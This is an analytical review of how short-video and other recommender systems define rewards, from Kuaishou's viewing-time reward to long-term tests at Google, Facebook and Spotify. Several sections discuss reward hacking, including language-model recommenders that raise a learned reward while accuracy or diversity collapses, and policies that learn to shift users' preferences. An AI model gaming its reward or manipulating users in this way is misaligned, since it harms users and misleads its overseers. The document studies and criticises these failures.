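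The Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and thought its parental controls demanded too much time and skill from parents. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks (including at night) and adapting the recommender. Only the last of these would require TikTok to change what it rewards. The Commission described that change vaguely in February and made it specific in November.

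Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, argues that addictive design is a property of the service as a whole. Autoplay keeps people watching, notifications bring them back, and the recommender raises the chance that the next video will be worth waiting for. She compares not knowing when a good video will appear to playing a slot machine. "Reward" here means the user's pleasure, not the quantity the recommender is trained to increase. If she is right, a test that removed one feature might show little effect because the others would compensate.

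The scientific evidence is less settled than the word "addictive" suggests. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reviewed it in *Addictive online design*, published on 11 November 2026. The review covers the business model, the common features, the psychological mechanisms behind them and what is known about policy measures, including gaps in knowledge and points of debate. Its summary is cautious about the consequences, referring to "potential problematic uses" that "might result" from such design and to potential risks to well-being.

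ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, criticised the Commission's Digital Fairness Act, a proposed consumer law that also deals with addictive features, a day after the proposal. Patrick Grady, ITIF's head of European technology policy, said social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, citing "the EU's own research" without naming it. He also said that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "excessive" use could apply to books or television.

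Grady is right that heavy use alone doesn't prove addiction, but Kleinberg and colleagues showed with their model that it doesn't prove satisfaction either. This undermines TikTok's use of time as evidence that people want more of the same. The Commission's case also doesn't depend on a diagnosis. The DSA requires platforms to properly assess and reduce risks to well-being, and a feed could worsen someone's sleep or eating disorder even if their use doesn't meet any clinical definition of addiction. Evidence is still needed to establish whether TikTok's feed does this, and to how many people.

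American courts have approached the subject through liability for harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case about addiction to their platforms. Poruri's column *A Software engineer shares why we can't stop doomscrolling* describes the outcome as a ruling that the two companies had intentionally built addictive products, but the legal findings may be narrower.

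The case concerned the design of the products as a whole. A jury can hold a company responsible for a product's design without deciding how much of the harm came from the recommender, autoplay or notifications, or whether a different reward would have prevented it. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about reward misspecification, although it gives firms a financial reason to investigate it. TikTok has since settled a case in Alabama. European officials said their own demands go further, because the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system.

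## Kuaishou: reinforcement learning on viewing time at full scale

Unlike TikTok, the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has published the exact rule that turns a person's viewing into a reward. The OneRec Team's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the rule, the training equation and the results of live tests on Kuaishou's main app and Kuaishou Lite, which together have 400 million daily users. The reward consists mostly of viewing time, the signal that the European Commission wants TikTok to stop using.

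### From a viewing history to a video

YouTube nominates candidate videos with one set of models and ranks them with another. OneRec does both jobs with a single model that generates a recommendation much as a language model generates text. A separate program gives every video three codes that summarise its characteristics. OneRec reads the user's profile and viewing history, then predicts the codes one at a time:

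P(video | user) = P(s₁ | user) × P(s₂ | user, s₁) × P(s₃ | user, s₁, s₂)

If the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the video has a probability of 0.001. To find good candidates quickly, the live system uses beam search, which keeps the 512 most probable partial sequences at each step and extends only those. Beam search can therefore drop a video with an unlikely first code before the model computes the probabilities of its other two codes.

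In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the codes of the newest video each user was shown. This mostly teaches it to imitate Kuaishou's existing recommenders. A later stage uses a reward to shift it towards videos that people respond to well.

In version 1, the reward came from a separate model, which scored each video OneRec generated by combining several objectives. Generating and scoring the videos took a lot of computation, so this was done for only about 1% of users. The engineers also worried about reward hacking, in which the policy could learn to exploit biases in the reward model, but they give no example of it.

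### Version 2's reward

Version 2 learns from people who actually saw the videos. The engineers chose viewing time because it is the densest signal they have and correlates closely with the company's main business measures (time spent in the app and LT7, a measure of seven-day retention).

Raw viewing time would favour long videos, as YouTube's watch time did. The engineers therefore compare each view with the same person's earlier views of videos of similar length. They put a video of length d into a group:

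group = ⌊log_β(d + ε)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, ε is a tiny constant that prevents numerical errors, and β sets the width of the groups. With β = 2, one group covers videos of 16 to 32 seconds, the next 32 to 64, and the next 64 to 128. The groups widen because long videos are rarer. A new view then gets a score between 0 and 1:

q = share of the user's earlier views in that group that were no longer than this one

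Finally, the system takes a batch of views and finds the cutoff τ that separates the top quarter of scores from the rest. The reward A is

- +1 if q is above τ and the user did not press "dislike" or give similar negative feedback
- −1 if the user did give such feedback
- 0 in all other cases.

In this invented example, β is 2 and a user has watched eight videos.

| Group | Lengths of past videos (seconds) | Time watched (seconds) |
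|---|---|---|
| 16–32 seconds | 18, 20, 25, 30 | 6, 12, 18, 24 |
| 64–128 seconds | 70, 80, 100, 120 | 10, 20, 35, 60 |

She now watches four more. Suppose the cutoff for the batch is 0.7.

| New video | Length | Watched | Score q | Dislike? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card trick | 22 s | 20 s | 3/4 = 0.75 | No | +1 |
| Recipe | 90 s | 30 s | 2/4 = 0.50 | No | 0 |
| Prank | 28 s | 3 s | 0/4 = 0 | No | 0 |
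| Street fight | 110 s | 90 s | 4/4 = 1 | Yes | −1 |

The adjustment ranks the card trick above the recipe, as intended, even though she spent ten fewer seconds on it. Some bias towards longer videos remains, because a 120-second video can still be watched for longer than a 70-second one in the same group. Narrower groups would reduce this bias but leave fewer past views for comparison.

The prank she skipped after three seconds gets the same zero as the recipe. Version 2 therefore learns directly from rejection only when people explicitly state it, although the app records every skip.

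The reward is also relative. About a quarter of the views in a batch count as successes, except any that also drew a dislike, even if everyone is bored. And if a user starts watching everything for longer, later videos need more viewing time from her to get the same score. The reward therefore shows which videos held people's attention best, but it doesn't measure whether the whole feed is getting better or worse.

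### How the reward changes the model

Training adjusts the model to increase the average of

A × π_new / π_old

where π_new is the probability of the video's codes under the model in training, and π_old is their probability when the app showed the video. The engineers have π_old for videos that OneRec chose. They could not recover it for videos from the older recommendation pipeline, so they set it equal to the model's current probability. As a result, these videos get no correction for what the older pipeline preferred to show. In YouTube's simulation with ten videos, leaving out this correction produced a bad policy from a perfectly specified reward.

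The engineers also limit how strongly a dislike can affect the model. The usual update to a code's probability π is scaled by 1/π, so a dislike of something the model already considers very unlikely can destabilise training. For such dislikes, their method, Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization, uses a factor of roughly 1/(1 − π) instead. At π = 0.01, a reward of +1 on a video from the older pipeline is scaled by 100, but a reward of −1 is scaled by only about 1.01. The limit is sensible because there is little probability left to remove, but it means a dislike and a long view can have very different effects even when their rewards are the same size.

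The engineers call this reinforcement learning, and it uses a policy-gradient method, but it does not plan over a sequence of videos. The model's three steps produce the codes of a single video, and A does not depend on what the user does afterwards. In this respect OneRec is closer to a contextual bandit than to YouTube's REINFORCE recommender. The engineers acknowledge that their rules link short-term and long-term returns without letting the model optimise long-term value directly.

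### What happened in live tests

By the time of these tests, OneRec served 25% of Kuaishou's traffic, so the engineers could train version 2 on reactions to its own recommendations. To measure the effect, they tested two models with the same reward on separate groups of users. One model learned only from views of videos that the older pipeline had chosen. The other also learned from views of videos that OneRec had chosen. Both used about the same amount of data. The table shows the changes relative to version 1.

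| Measure | Main app, older pipeline only | Main app, OneRec's views added | Lite, older pipeline only | Lite, OneRec's views added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.165% | +0.227% | +0.159% | +0.353% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% | +0.396% | +0.104% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% | −2.231% | +0.575% |
| Likes | −0.186% | +2.897% | −0.534% | +4.956% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% | −4.860% | +5.067% |
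| Forwards | −2.162% | +3.426% | +0.775% | +5.783% |

When the engineers used only data from the older pipeline, people watched for longer but saw fewer videos and commented much less. Watch time per video rose by about 2% on the main app. One would expect this from a reward that counts viewing time and ignores comments. When the engineers added OneRec's own views, watch time per video hardly changed, and people watched more videos and commented more. The reward was the same in both groups, so it alone cannot have caused the fall in comments.

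The engineers attribute the improvement to the system's learning from its own choices. This is plausible, since a model can learn more about its mistakes from its own recommendations than from another system's. However, comments on the main app rose by 6.392% in the table but by only 0.944% in a later test with what the engineers describe as the same setting. They give no margins of error, so the evidence that comments rose instead of falling is stronger than the evidence for how much they rose.

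The later test also compared the new reward with a learned reward model like the one in version 1. All three groups used version 2's architecture. These are the results on the main app, again relative to version 1.

| Measure | Reward model | Viewing time and dislikes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
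| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
| Forwards | +12.024% | +0.803% | +5.270% |

The new reward did slightly better than the reward model on time in the app, which the engineers call the most important metric, but the reward model did far better on likes, comments and forwards, which they use as supporting evidence about users' experience. That is not surprising, because the reward model's score combined several objectives. If the policy had badly exploited that score, some of these live measures should have fallen, but none did. The engineers then used only the new reward in the main deployment test, to keep the system simple.

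That test covered 5% of traffic for a week, with a larger model and a longer viewing history. Time in the app rose by 0.467% on the main app and 0.741% on Lite. For someone who spends an hour a day on the main app, the gain is about 17 seconds. LT7 rose by 0.069% on the main app and 0.034% on Lite. These results are good evidence that version 2 as a whole does better than version 1 on Kuaishou's business measures, but the architecture changed along with the reward.

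### New videos lose their audience

In the main test, version 2 handled only some of the group's requests. The engineers therefore ran another test on 1% of traffic with caching disabled, so that version 2 answered every request. Likes on the main app rose by 15.0%, comments by 29.2% and forwards by 24.7%. But views of "cold-start" videos, new videos with little or no viewing record, fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Lite. "Cluster density", presumably a measure of how similar the recommended videos are, rose by 11.7% on the main app and 7.9% on Lite.

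*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* calls this a critical challenge and leaves it for future work. Its main results table shows improvements in every measure, but has no row for new videos.

The reward counts only the viewer's reaction, so it leaves out effects on people who make videos. It also puts new videos at a disadvantage that can reinforce itself. A video that nobody sees cannot receive a +1, and without one the next version of the model is unlikely to show it. The comparison with version 1 can't establish how much of the fall came from this, because the two versions also differ in architecture. To find out, Kuaishou would have to run version 2 with two different rewards and count views of new videos under each.

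The test also can't show how creators would respond to a full launch. A 44.7% drop in new videos' views within 1% of the traffic reduces their total views by less than half a percent, which few creators would notice. If the same drop spread to all of Kuaishou's traffic, many creators might stop posting. Viewers in every test group would then have fewer new videos to watch, so an A/B test comparing the groups would miss the loss.

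### Do models really exploit learned rewards?

Kuaishou's comparison shows no clear reward hacking, but other experiments give its engineers good reason to worry about it. *OxygenREC-v2* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese online retailer JD.com, explains how it happens. A ranking model used as the reward gives unreliable scores to recommendations unlike those in its training data. The policy can then raise its score by finding items that the ranking model overrates, without improving the recommendations.

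*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of failure in a language model trained to predict the next item a person would choose. When the model earned 1 for the right item and 0 for anything else, the right item was among its top ten suggestions 17.1% of the time on Amazon data about industrial and scientific products. The figure was 8.9% when the reward was a conventional recommender's score, and 5.9% when it was the similarity in meaning between the suggested item and the right one. The last two rewards kept rising during training while accuracy declined.

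Accuracy here means agreement with a record of past choices. A recommender that improves on those choices will sometimes disagree with them, so a small drop in accuracy need not be bad. But a drop of around half is hard to explain that way.

A milder version appears in work on Kuaishou's live-streaming service. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, trained a recommender on predicted rewards with two common methods. The predicted reward for clicks rose by 0.97% and 1.95%, while agreement with the record of what users chose fell by 0.69% and 0.40%. As an alternative, they left the trained generator alone and added the reward during beam search:

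score = log P + R/β

P is the generator's probability for the next code, R is the predicted reward, and β here controls how much the reward matters. This makes the objective easier to change, but the team still has to choose one. Guiding the search towards gifts raised the predicted reward for gifts by 5.66% and lowered the predicted reward for clicks by 0.62%. For the live test, the team chose clicks, partly because they are denser and more stable than gifts or follows. Over two weeks, the click rate rose by 0.392% and watch time by 0.689%.

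A learned reward can also narrow recommendations with little loss of accuracy. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) again used a conventional recommender's scores to train a language model. They counted how many different items the model ranked first across all test users. On Amazon beauty products, this number fell from 1,317 before training to 837 after, while the share of users whose next item was in the top ten fell only from 8.51% to 8.43%. On sports products, the number fell from 840 to 169, and accuracy also dropped.

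When the researchers let the conventional recommender rank the products itself, it put 3,407 different beauty products in first place, so it was not simply suggesting the same items to everyone. They traced part of the collapse to the average score that each item gets across all users. Suppose a popular shampoo scores 8.2 for Ana and 8 on average, while a specialist soap scores 5 for her and 3 on average. The shampoo has the higher raw reward, although the soap suits her unusually well. If training subtracts each item's average, the shampoo's reward is 0.2 and the soap's is 2.

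This correction raised the number of different beauty products ranked first to 1,830, from 32 when the model trained on the averages alone. The experiment is strong evidence that the average scores contribute to the collapse, but it used past purchase data, so it can't show how real users would respond to the wider choice.

Kuaishou's reward has no adjustment of this kind. It compares a view with the user's other views, but a video that nearly everyone watches to the end can receive +1 from nearly all of them. This could help explain why new videos lost views, but the Amazon experiments do not establish that it did. A feed can evidently narrow even when its reward comes from recorded behaviour instead of a model's predictions.

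### How directly viewing time reflects preferences

The OneRec engineers argue that user feedback signals "directly reflect real user preferences" and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. This is partly right. A reward can be wrong because a model mispredicts what people will do, or because what people do differs from what they want. Using recorded viewing removes the first error but not the second.

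As in the TikTok example, a distressing video that holds a viewer's attention can score highly, and unless the viewer presses "dislike", training makes the system more likely to recommend it. Creators can also exploit the reward by promising a surprising result at the start of a video and withholding it until the last second. People may watch such a video for longer than others of the same length and still feel cheated, so comparing videos of similar length doesn't prevent this.

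The reward also reflects preference less directly than the engineers' wording suggests. They chose the groups, set the cutoff at the top quarter, and decided to ignore skips. Different choices would turn the same behaviour into different rewards.

The live tests can't settle the question, since the engineers chose viewing time because it correlates with time in the app, then judged the result mainly by time in the app. They conclude that they have linked short-term viewing to "long-term satisfaction", but they report no survey answers. Tang and colleagues describe version 2 more cautiously. They say it reduces the risk of reward hacking, but positive signals are still sparse and credit is still hard to assign among several objectives.

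### Training on questionnaires

Asking people whether they liked a video is a more direct way to find out, and YouTube did this for its survey-based reward. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes a 2026 system that trains on answers to a single question, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can choose "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without leaving the video.

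The test site is probably Kuaishou, since nearly all of the authors work there and the paper's business measures match those in the OneRec tests, but the paper describes the site only as a short-video platform. The system tested is a conventional ranking model, so the results do not show that OneRec's reward includes questionnaires.

The platform shows the question on about 0.5% of video views, and users click an answer less than 2% of the time. A million views therefore produce fewer than 100 answers. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. This ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but it excludes most videos that they skip right away.

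The engineers gave the few questionnaire answers their own small set of parameters so that behavioural data would not overwhelm them. This part of the model learns to rank videos that satisfied people above those that did not. An additional training term compares such pairs and pushes the main ranking model, which still learns from behaviour, towards the same order. This is supervised training on preferences and does not count rewards from later videos, so it is not strictly reinforcement learning.

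In a seven-day test on 5.1% of traffic, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.929% in one part of the service and 0.531% in another. The measure of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.652% and 1.129%. Time in the app also rose, by 0.401% and 0.344%. At least over one week, the platform got better answers without losing engagement, whereas Facebook lost engagement in its first "bad for the world" test.

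These results are better evidence about satisfaction than anything in the OneRec tests, although they depend on the small minority of users who respond. The engineers checked the questionnaire by showing that satisfied answers went with higher-than-average engagement and dissatisfied answers with lower. This makes the answers look credible, but only answers that disagree with behaviour could correct a reward based on viewing time. The question is also about immediate experience, so it will miss a viewer who enjoys each video but later regrets the time spent watching.

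### Why retention makes a difficult reward

A firm that wants people to return could try to reward the recommender directly for return visits. *PrefRec* (Xue, Cai and colleagues, 2023), a project with Kuaishou, explains why this is difficult. The system can record viewing time after every video, but a return visit only once per session, perhaps days later. If someone begins to visit more often, nobody can tell which of several hundred recommendations was responsible. Giving the whole reward at the end of a session leaves the policy with very little to learn from, while giving smaller rewards for clicks along the way brings back the proxy the firm wanted to avoid.

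Their solution is to learn the reward from comparisons. A "teacher", either a person or a program with fixed criteria, sees two histories of user behaviour and chooses the better one. A model then gives every recommendation in each history a reward, and adds these up to get totals R₀ and R₁. It predicts the teacher's choice with the formula

P(history 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁))

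If the totals are 2 and 3, the model gives the second history a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the rewards so that these predictions match the teacher's actual choices, and a reinforcement-learning policy then maximises the discounted sum of the rewards. This is reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because the value of a recommendation can include rewards that come after it.

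The method gives the policy a reward at every step, but it does not fully solve the problem of assigning credit to individual recommendations. Three recommendations with rewards of 1, 1 and 1 have the same total as three with rewards of 3, 0 and 0, so a single comparison can't show which split is right. The model has to infer the split from patterns across many histories. The reward is also a learned model, which a policy may be able to exploit.

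Xue and colleagues report that the method beat earlier ones on three tasks built from a dataset they collected. They describe it as learning from "human preferences", but the preferences come from the teacher rather than the users. In their main example, the teacher prefers a history in which someone visits more often and watches more videos per visit, as a sign of satisfaction, so compulsive use of the app would also count as success.

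## Longer horizons: advertisements, notifications and podcasts

Rewarding return visits directly is difficult, but firms can still account for long-term effects. Google, Facebook and Spotify each found that optimising for a metric measured within minutes or days led to worse results months later, and each changed its system's objective. Those worse results hurt the firms themselves, which gave them a reason to run long and expensive tests.

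### How Google measured blindness to advertisements

Google earns money when people click on the advertisements beside its search results, so showing more of them can look profitable in a short test. But people who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore them, which Google's engineers call ads blindness. The opposite, ads sightedness, develops when good advertisements make people more willing to click. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the engineers measured both.

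Running an ordinary A/B test for longer is not enough to measure what people learn. Suppose one group sees three advertisements per page and another sees two. After three months, the difference in click rates reflects both what people have learned and the immediate effect of the extra advertisement. That immediate effect changes with the seasons and with other updates to the system, and these changes can be larger than the effect of learning. The team found it practically impossible to separate the two effects with a statistical model.

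Their first solution was to show both groups the same pages for a period after the test. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what they had seen earlier. But the team learned nothing until the test ended, often after several months.

The researchers then added a group whose members changed every day. Google's tests usually follow cookies, the small files that identify a returning browser. Each day, the system picked cookies at random from a large pool that normally got the old version, and showed those browsers the new version for that day only. Both this group and the long-term test group got the new version, but only users in the long-term group had months of experience with it. The difference between the two groups' click rates measured how much that experience had changed users' clicking so far.

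In a hypothetical example, a page has two advertisements, each with a 3.2% chance of a click, so 100 pages produce 6.4 clicks. With three advertisements per page, people new to the change click on each 2.4% of the time, which makes 7.2 clicks, a gain of 12.5%. If people who have seen the extra advertisements for months click 15% less often than people new to them, 100 pages produce only 6.1 clicks, so Google eventually gets fewer clicks than it did with two advertisements.

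The team tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, people's willingness to click approached a new level along roughly the same kind of curve:

learned change after t days = L(1 − e^(−at))

L is the final change, which differed from test to test, and a is the speed of learning, which was about the same in all of them. Because a varied so little, experimenters can estimate L early. If a were 0.02, people would have done 45% of their learning by day 30, so a fall of 6.8% by then would imply a final fall of about 15%.

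The engineers also built a model that predicted the final change from measurements in a short test. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the change depended on the relevance of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked, and on the quality of the pages they led to. Google used these findings to change how it judged experiments. In 2011 it changed the formula that ranks advertisements to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It later cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the team reports was good for both users and the business.

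People used long experiments, not reinforcement learning, to correct a formula and the metric they used to judge changes to it. The evidence that users learn is strong, because the comparison holds the current page constant. The evidence that the model predicts new cases well is weaker, because each data point required a study of about three months and the team had few of them. The experiments also measure willingness to click on advertisements, which reflects only part of what people want from a search engine. The tests assigned cookies to groups, so they could not show how advertisers would respond.

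### Which notifications Facebook sent, and how many

Facebook had a similar problem with push notifications, the alerts an app sends to a phone. It used to filter them with a value model that combined the predicted chances of a click and of a meaningful interaction. In *Horizon*, a paper on Facebook's reinforcement-learning software, Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) identify two faults in this model. It missed effects that appeared long after a notification was sent, and it did not measure how much the notification added to what the person would have done anyway.

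The replacement was reinforcement learning in the strict sense. Each time Facebook had a possible notification for someone, the policy chose to send it or drop it. The reward counted the person's interactions and activity on Facebook and subtracted a penalty for sending. A neural network estimated the discounted future reward, Q, of each choice, and the app sent the notification if

sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold

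The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose Ana opens Facebook every morning and has a 60% chance of clicking on a birthday reminder. Her values might be 10.1 for sending it and 10.0 for dropping it, which gives 0.52. Ben rarely visits and has only a 20% chance of clicking on news of a reply, but his values are 6 for sending and 5 for dropping, which gives 0.73. With a threshold of 0.6, the system sends Ben's notification and drops Ana's, the reverse of what it would do if it ranked by clicks.

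The penalty accounts for the interruption a notification causes. Gauci and colleagues say it was meant to control the volume of notifications, but they do not give its size. The software also adjusted the threshold automatically to keep the share of notifications sent close to the earlier system's. If the penalty was the same for every notification, this adjustment probably cancelled much of its effect, because a higher penalty would lower every score and the software would then lower the threshold. The policy therefore seems to have changed which notifications people received more than how many.

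In a live test, the new policy at first performed about as well as the old system, then outperformed it as it retrained each day on the results of its own choices. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions for certain types of notification, but give no figures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still calls their paper the clearest public account of the infrastructure such a system needs. But activity was part of the reward, so its increase shows that the training worked and is little evidence of whether people welcomed the notifications.

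A later experiment, which ran for more than a year, tested the volume of notifications. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook filtered one group's notifications to leave only relevant ones. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. A firm that judged the change by time spent in the first weeks would have gone back to sending more notifications. The paper does not give the size of either effect or connect the test to the Horizon policy.

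One plausible reason for the reversal is that people who receive too many alerts turn them off. Yan points out in *Push Notifications*, a review of industry practice, that the firm then permanently loses this way of reaching them. A reward for immediate clicks does not account for that loss.

Instagram's results support the same conclusion. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram sent far fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement, when it chose them by their estimated added effect instead of by predicted clicks. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that penalising repetitive notifications reduced the daily volume and raised the click rate. The 2022 result is more informative because dropping notifications that people rarely click will raise the click rate even if nobody's behaviour changes.

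### How often the long run reverses the result

Despite these cases, the 26 experts at the workshop behind *Evaluating for the Long Term* largely agreed that short tests don't usually mislead. Complete reversals are rare, and the public literature overstates how common they are because they are more interesting. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Microsoft looked for statistically significant results that later became significant in the opposite direction and found none.

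The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, including the quality and relevance of content. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once deliberately gave people worse results. Users put more effort into refining their searches, which could have looked like greater engagement if measured by the number of searches, but they gradually came back less often. So a short-term reward usually shows correctly whether a change helps or harms the firm, but it is least reliable for changes to quality and relevance, which critics of recommenders care about most.

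The reassuring evidence also has limits. Two months is short compared with the length of Facebook's notification test, and workshop participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. Firms also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run for a long time are not typical.

Replacing a long test with an early signal also lets the firm's own staff hack the reward, by raising the signal without improving the long-term outcome. Suppose past experiments show that people who are active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60. A team could raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification that morning, without giving anyone a reason to stay for two months. One workshop participant gave much the same example, and the workshop concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run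 long experiment.

### Podcasts that people keep listening to

Spotify looked further ahead than YouTube's REINFORCE recommender, which counted rewards over at most ten hours. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) observed that people often don't go on to follow the podcasts they are most likely to try. A system trained on immediate listening will therefore recommend too many shows that people sample only once.

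Crediting a recommendation with everything the user listens to over the next 60 days makes its own effect hard to detect, because one recommendation is a tiny part of those 60 days and people's listening varies a great deal anyway. Maystre and colleagues compare this to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. They therefore count only later listening to the recommended show, assuming that recommendations do most of their long-term good by helping people find particular shows to return to.

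The estimate has three steps. Spotify's existing models predict how the user will respond to the recommendation. Each possible response changes a compact summary of that user's history with the show. A "stickiness" model then uses the summary to predict how much the user will listen to the show in future. In simplified form,

long-term benefit = Σ P(response) × (later listening predicted after the response − later listening predicted now)

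Suppose a listener has a 30% chance of trying a celebrity interview show, and people like her who try it listen for another 40 minutes over the next two months. She has only a 12% chance of trying a history podcast, but people who try that one listen for another 200 minutes. If she would otherwise listen to neither, the expected benefits are 12 and 24 minutes, so the system recommends the history podcast.

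Early behaviour can stand in for later listening because the stickiness model was trained on what earlier listeners went on to do. Someone who plays three episodes in the first week might get a much higher prediction than someone who abandons one after a minute. *Impatient Bandits* (2023), also from Spotify, uses the same principle to explore new podcasts. The algorithm revises its estimate of a show as listening data arrives, without waiting for the whole period to end.

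Spotify's system is reinforcement learning in the strict sense, but a limited form of it. It estimates the long-term value of changing one recommendation while the rest of the system behaves as before, then updates only the component that makes that recommendation. Maystre and colleagues calculate that their assumptions about listening reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a more general method.

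In one A/B test, the system raised average listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users it affected. This figure covers only listening that came from recommendations, not all listening on Spotify. If recommendations had accounted for 10 of someone's 200 minutes, an 81% gain would add about 8 minutes, or 4% of the total, and some of those minutes could have replaced other listening. A larger test found significant improvements for the app as a whole, which is reassuring.

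### Newer substitutes for retention

Recent systems mostly reward an earlier behaviour that predicts return visits. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a search ranking at Pinterest, where people save images to look at again. The ranking uses predicted probabilities, rather than reinforcement learning, to favour items a user is likely to save and revisit. A later Pinterest paper, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, combines several such signals because no single one fully captures long-term value.

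"Long-term" can also mean minutes. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to plan over a single session on a video platform. Its policy increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. The paper describes this as better "user satisfaction", but the reward was a weighted sum of reactions predicted by the existing recommender, so the new policy would inherit any mistakes in those predictions or weights.

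A talk at QCon San Francisco (2024), a software conference, described reinforcement learning for retention on a service with millions of users, with rewards at several distances in the future. The speakers presented the choice of distance as a trade-off, because a visit tomorrow is easier to attribute to today's recommendations but a visit next month is closer to what the firm wants.

### Why people come back

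A longer horizon corrects mistakes that eventually reduce the firm's users or revenue. When people ignore advertisements or turn off notifications, the firm's metrics fall, and a long enough test will detect this. But retention is the same whether someone opens an app every day because they value it, because it has become a routine, or because they have tried to stop and failed.

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users quit only when their expected utility falls below zero, so retention does not show whether a user gains 20 units per session or almost nothing. If habit brings people back even when they expect to regret it, retention does not show whether their utility is negative either. A system rewarded for retention could then increase its reward by strengthening the habit, which would be a form of preference shift.

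Maystre and colleagues at Spotify set out to help people form "listening habits", which they treat as the route to satisfaction. This is probably right most of the time for a weekly history podcast. The same reasoning would be much less convincing for short videos watched at two in the morning. The equations would be identical in both cases, which makes it difficult to distinguish habits that satisfy people from habits that don't.

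People also leave for good reasons. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a live test of retention-focused recommendations on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform. The paper counts a user as lost if they were active in the four weeks before the test but never during it. Someone who has found a job and stopped looking therefore counts as a failure of the recommender.

Facebook has evidence that retention can improve without a detectable change in well-being. After it introduced "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of daily users mostly increased in tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between people given the new ranking and a group kept on the old one for six months. In another test from that year, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by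 0.5%. The well-being survey could have missed small benefits or harms, but the results give no reason to treat a rise in daily use as a comparable rise in well-being.

A more drastic experiment had people deactivate Facebook. Newport's summary in *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook* says that this freed an average of 60 minutes a day and slightly improved people's happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. Afterwards, participants planned to use Facebook much less. So people can keep returning to a service even if they are somewhat better off, on average, during a break from it. Because the experiment removed all of Facebook, it can't show how much of the effect came from the feed's reward.

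Surveys could help firms separate valued use from compulsion, depending on when they ask. Asking people a week later whether they wish they had used the app less would measure regret better than asking straight after a video. If a new reward raised both return visits and regret, the extra visits would be poor evidence that the reward served users better. People may exaggerate their regret because they think they ought to feel it, so firms would also need to check the answers against a choice with real consequences.

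One such choice is whether to pay for a limit on one's own use. The two users from the earlier example both view 20 items per session on average. The first enjoys all of them and would pay nothing for a tool that ended the session when the enjoyment stopped. The second gains 10 units of value while she is enjoying the session and loses all 10 by scrolling afterwards, so she would pay up to 10 units for the same tool.

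A firm could make such offers to random users in both groups of a retention test, with real money and an enforced limit. A higher average price in the group with the new reward would suggest that the reward had made unwanted use more common. The method would miss people who don't recognise that they have a problem, and people with little money might offer less for a limit they badly want. The firm could reduce the second problem by instead asking users how much it would have to pay them to accept the limit, because their answer would not depend on what they could afford.

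## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

A recommender can increase a reward such as total clicks either by finding things people already want or by changing people to make them easier to satisfy or predict. A policy rewarded over many steps could therefore learn to change its users, even though no engineer asked for that.

Researchers have studied this possibility mainly in simulations, where they can directly observe each artificial user's true preferences, which no live platform can do for real users.

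### Feedback loops without planning

Interests can drift to extremes even if the recommender never looks ahead. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, gave a simulated user a level of interest μ in each item, positive for liking and negative for dislike. The chance of a click is

P(click) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ))

Interest in an item rises by a small amount δ when the user clicks on it and falls by δ when the user ignores it. Suppose δ is 0.01. At an interest of 0.5, the user clicks 62% of the time, so interest rises by about 0.0024 per showing on average. At an interest of 2, the user clicks 88% of the time, and the average rise is about 0.0076. Interest therefore grows faster the higher it is, and below zero the same process turns mild dislike into strong dislike.

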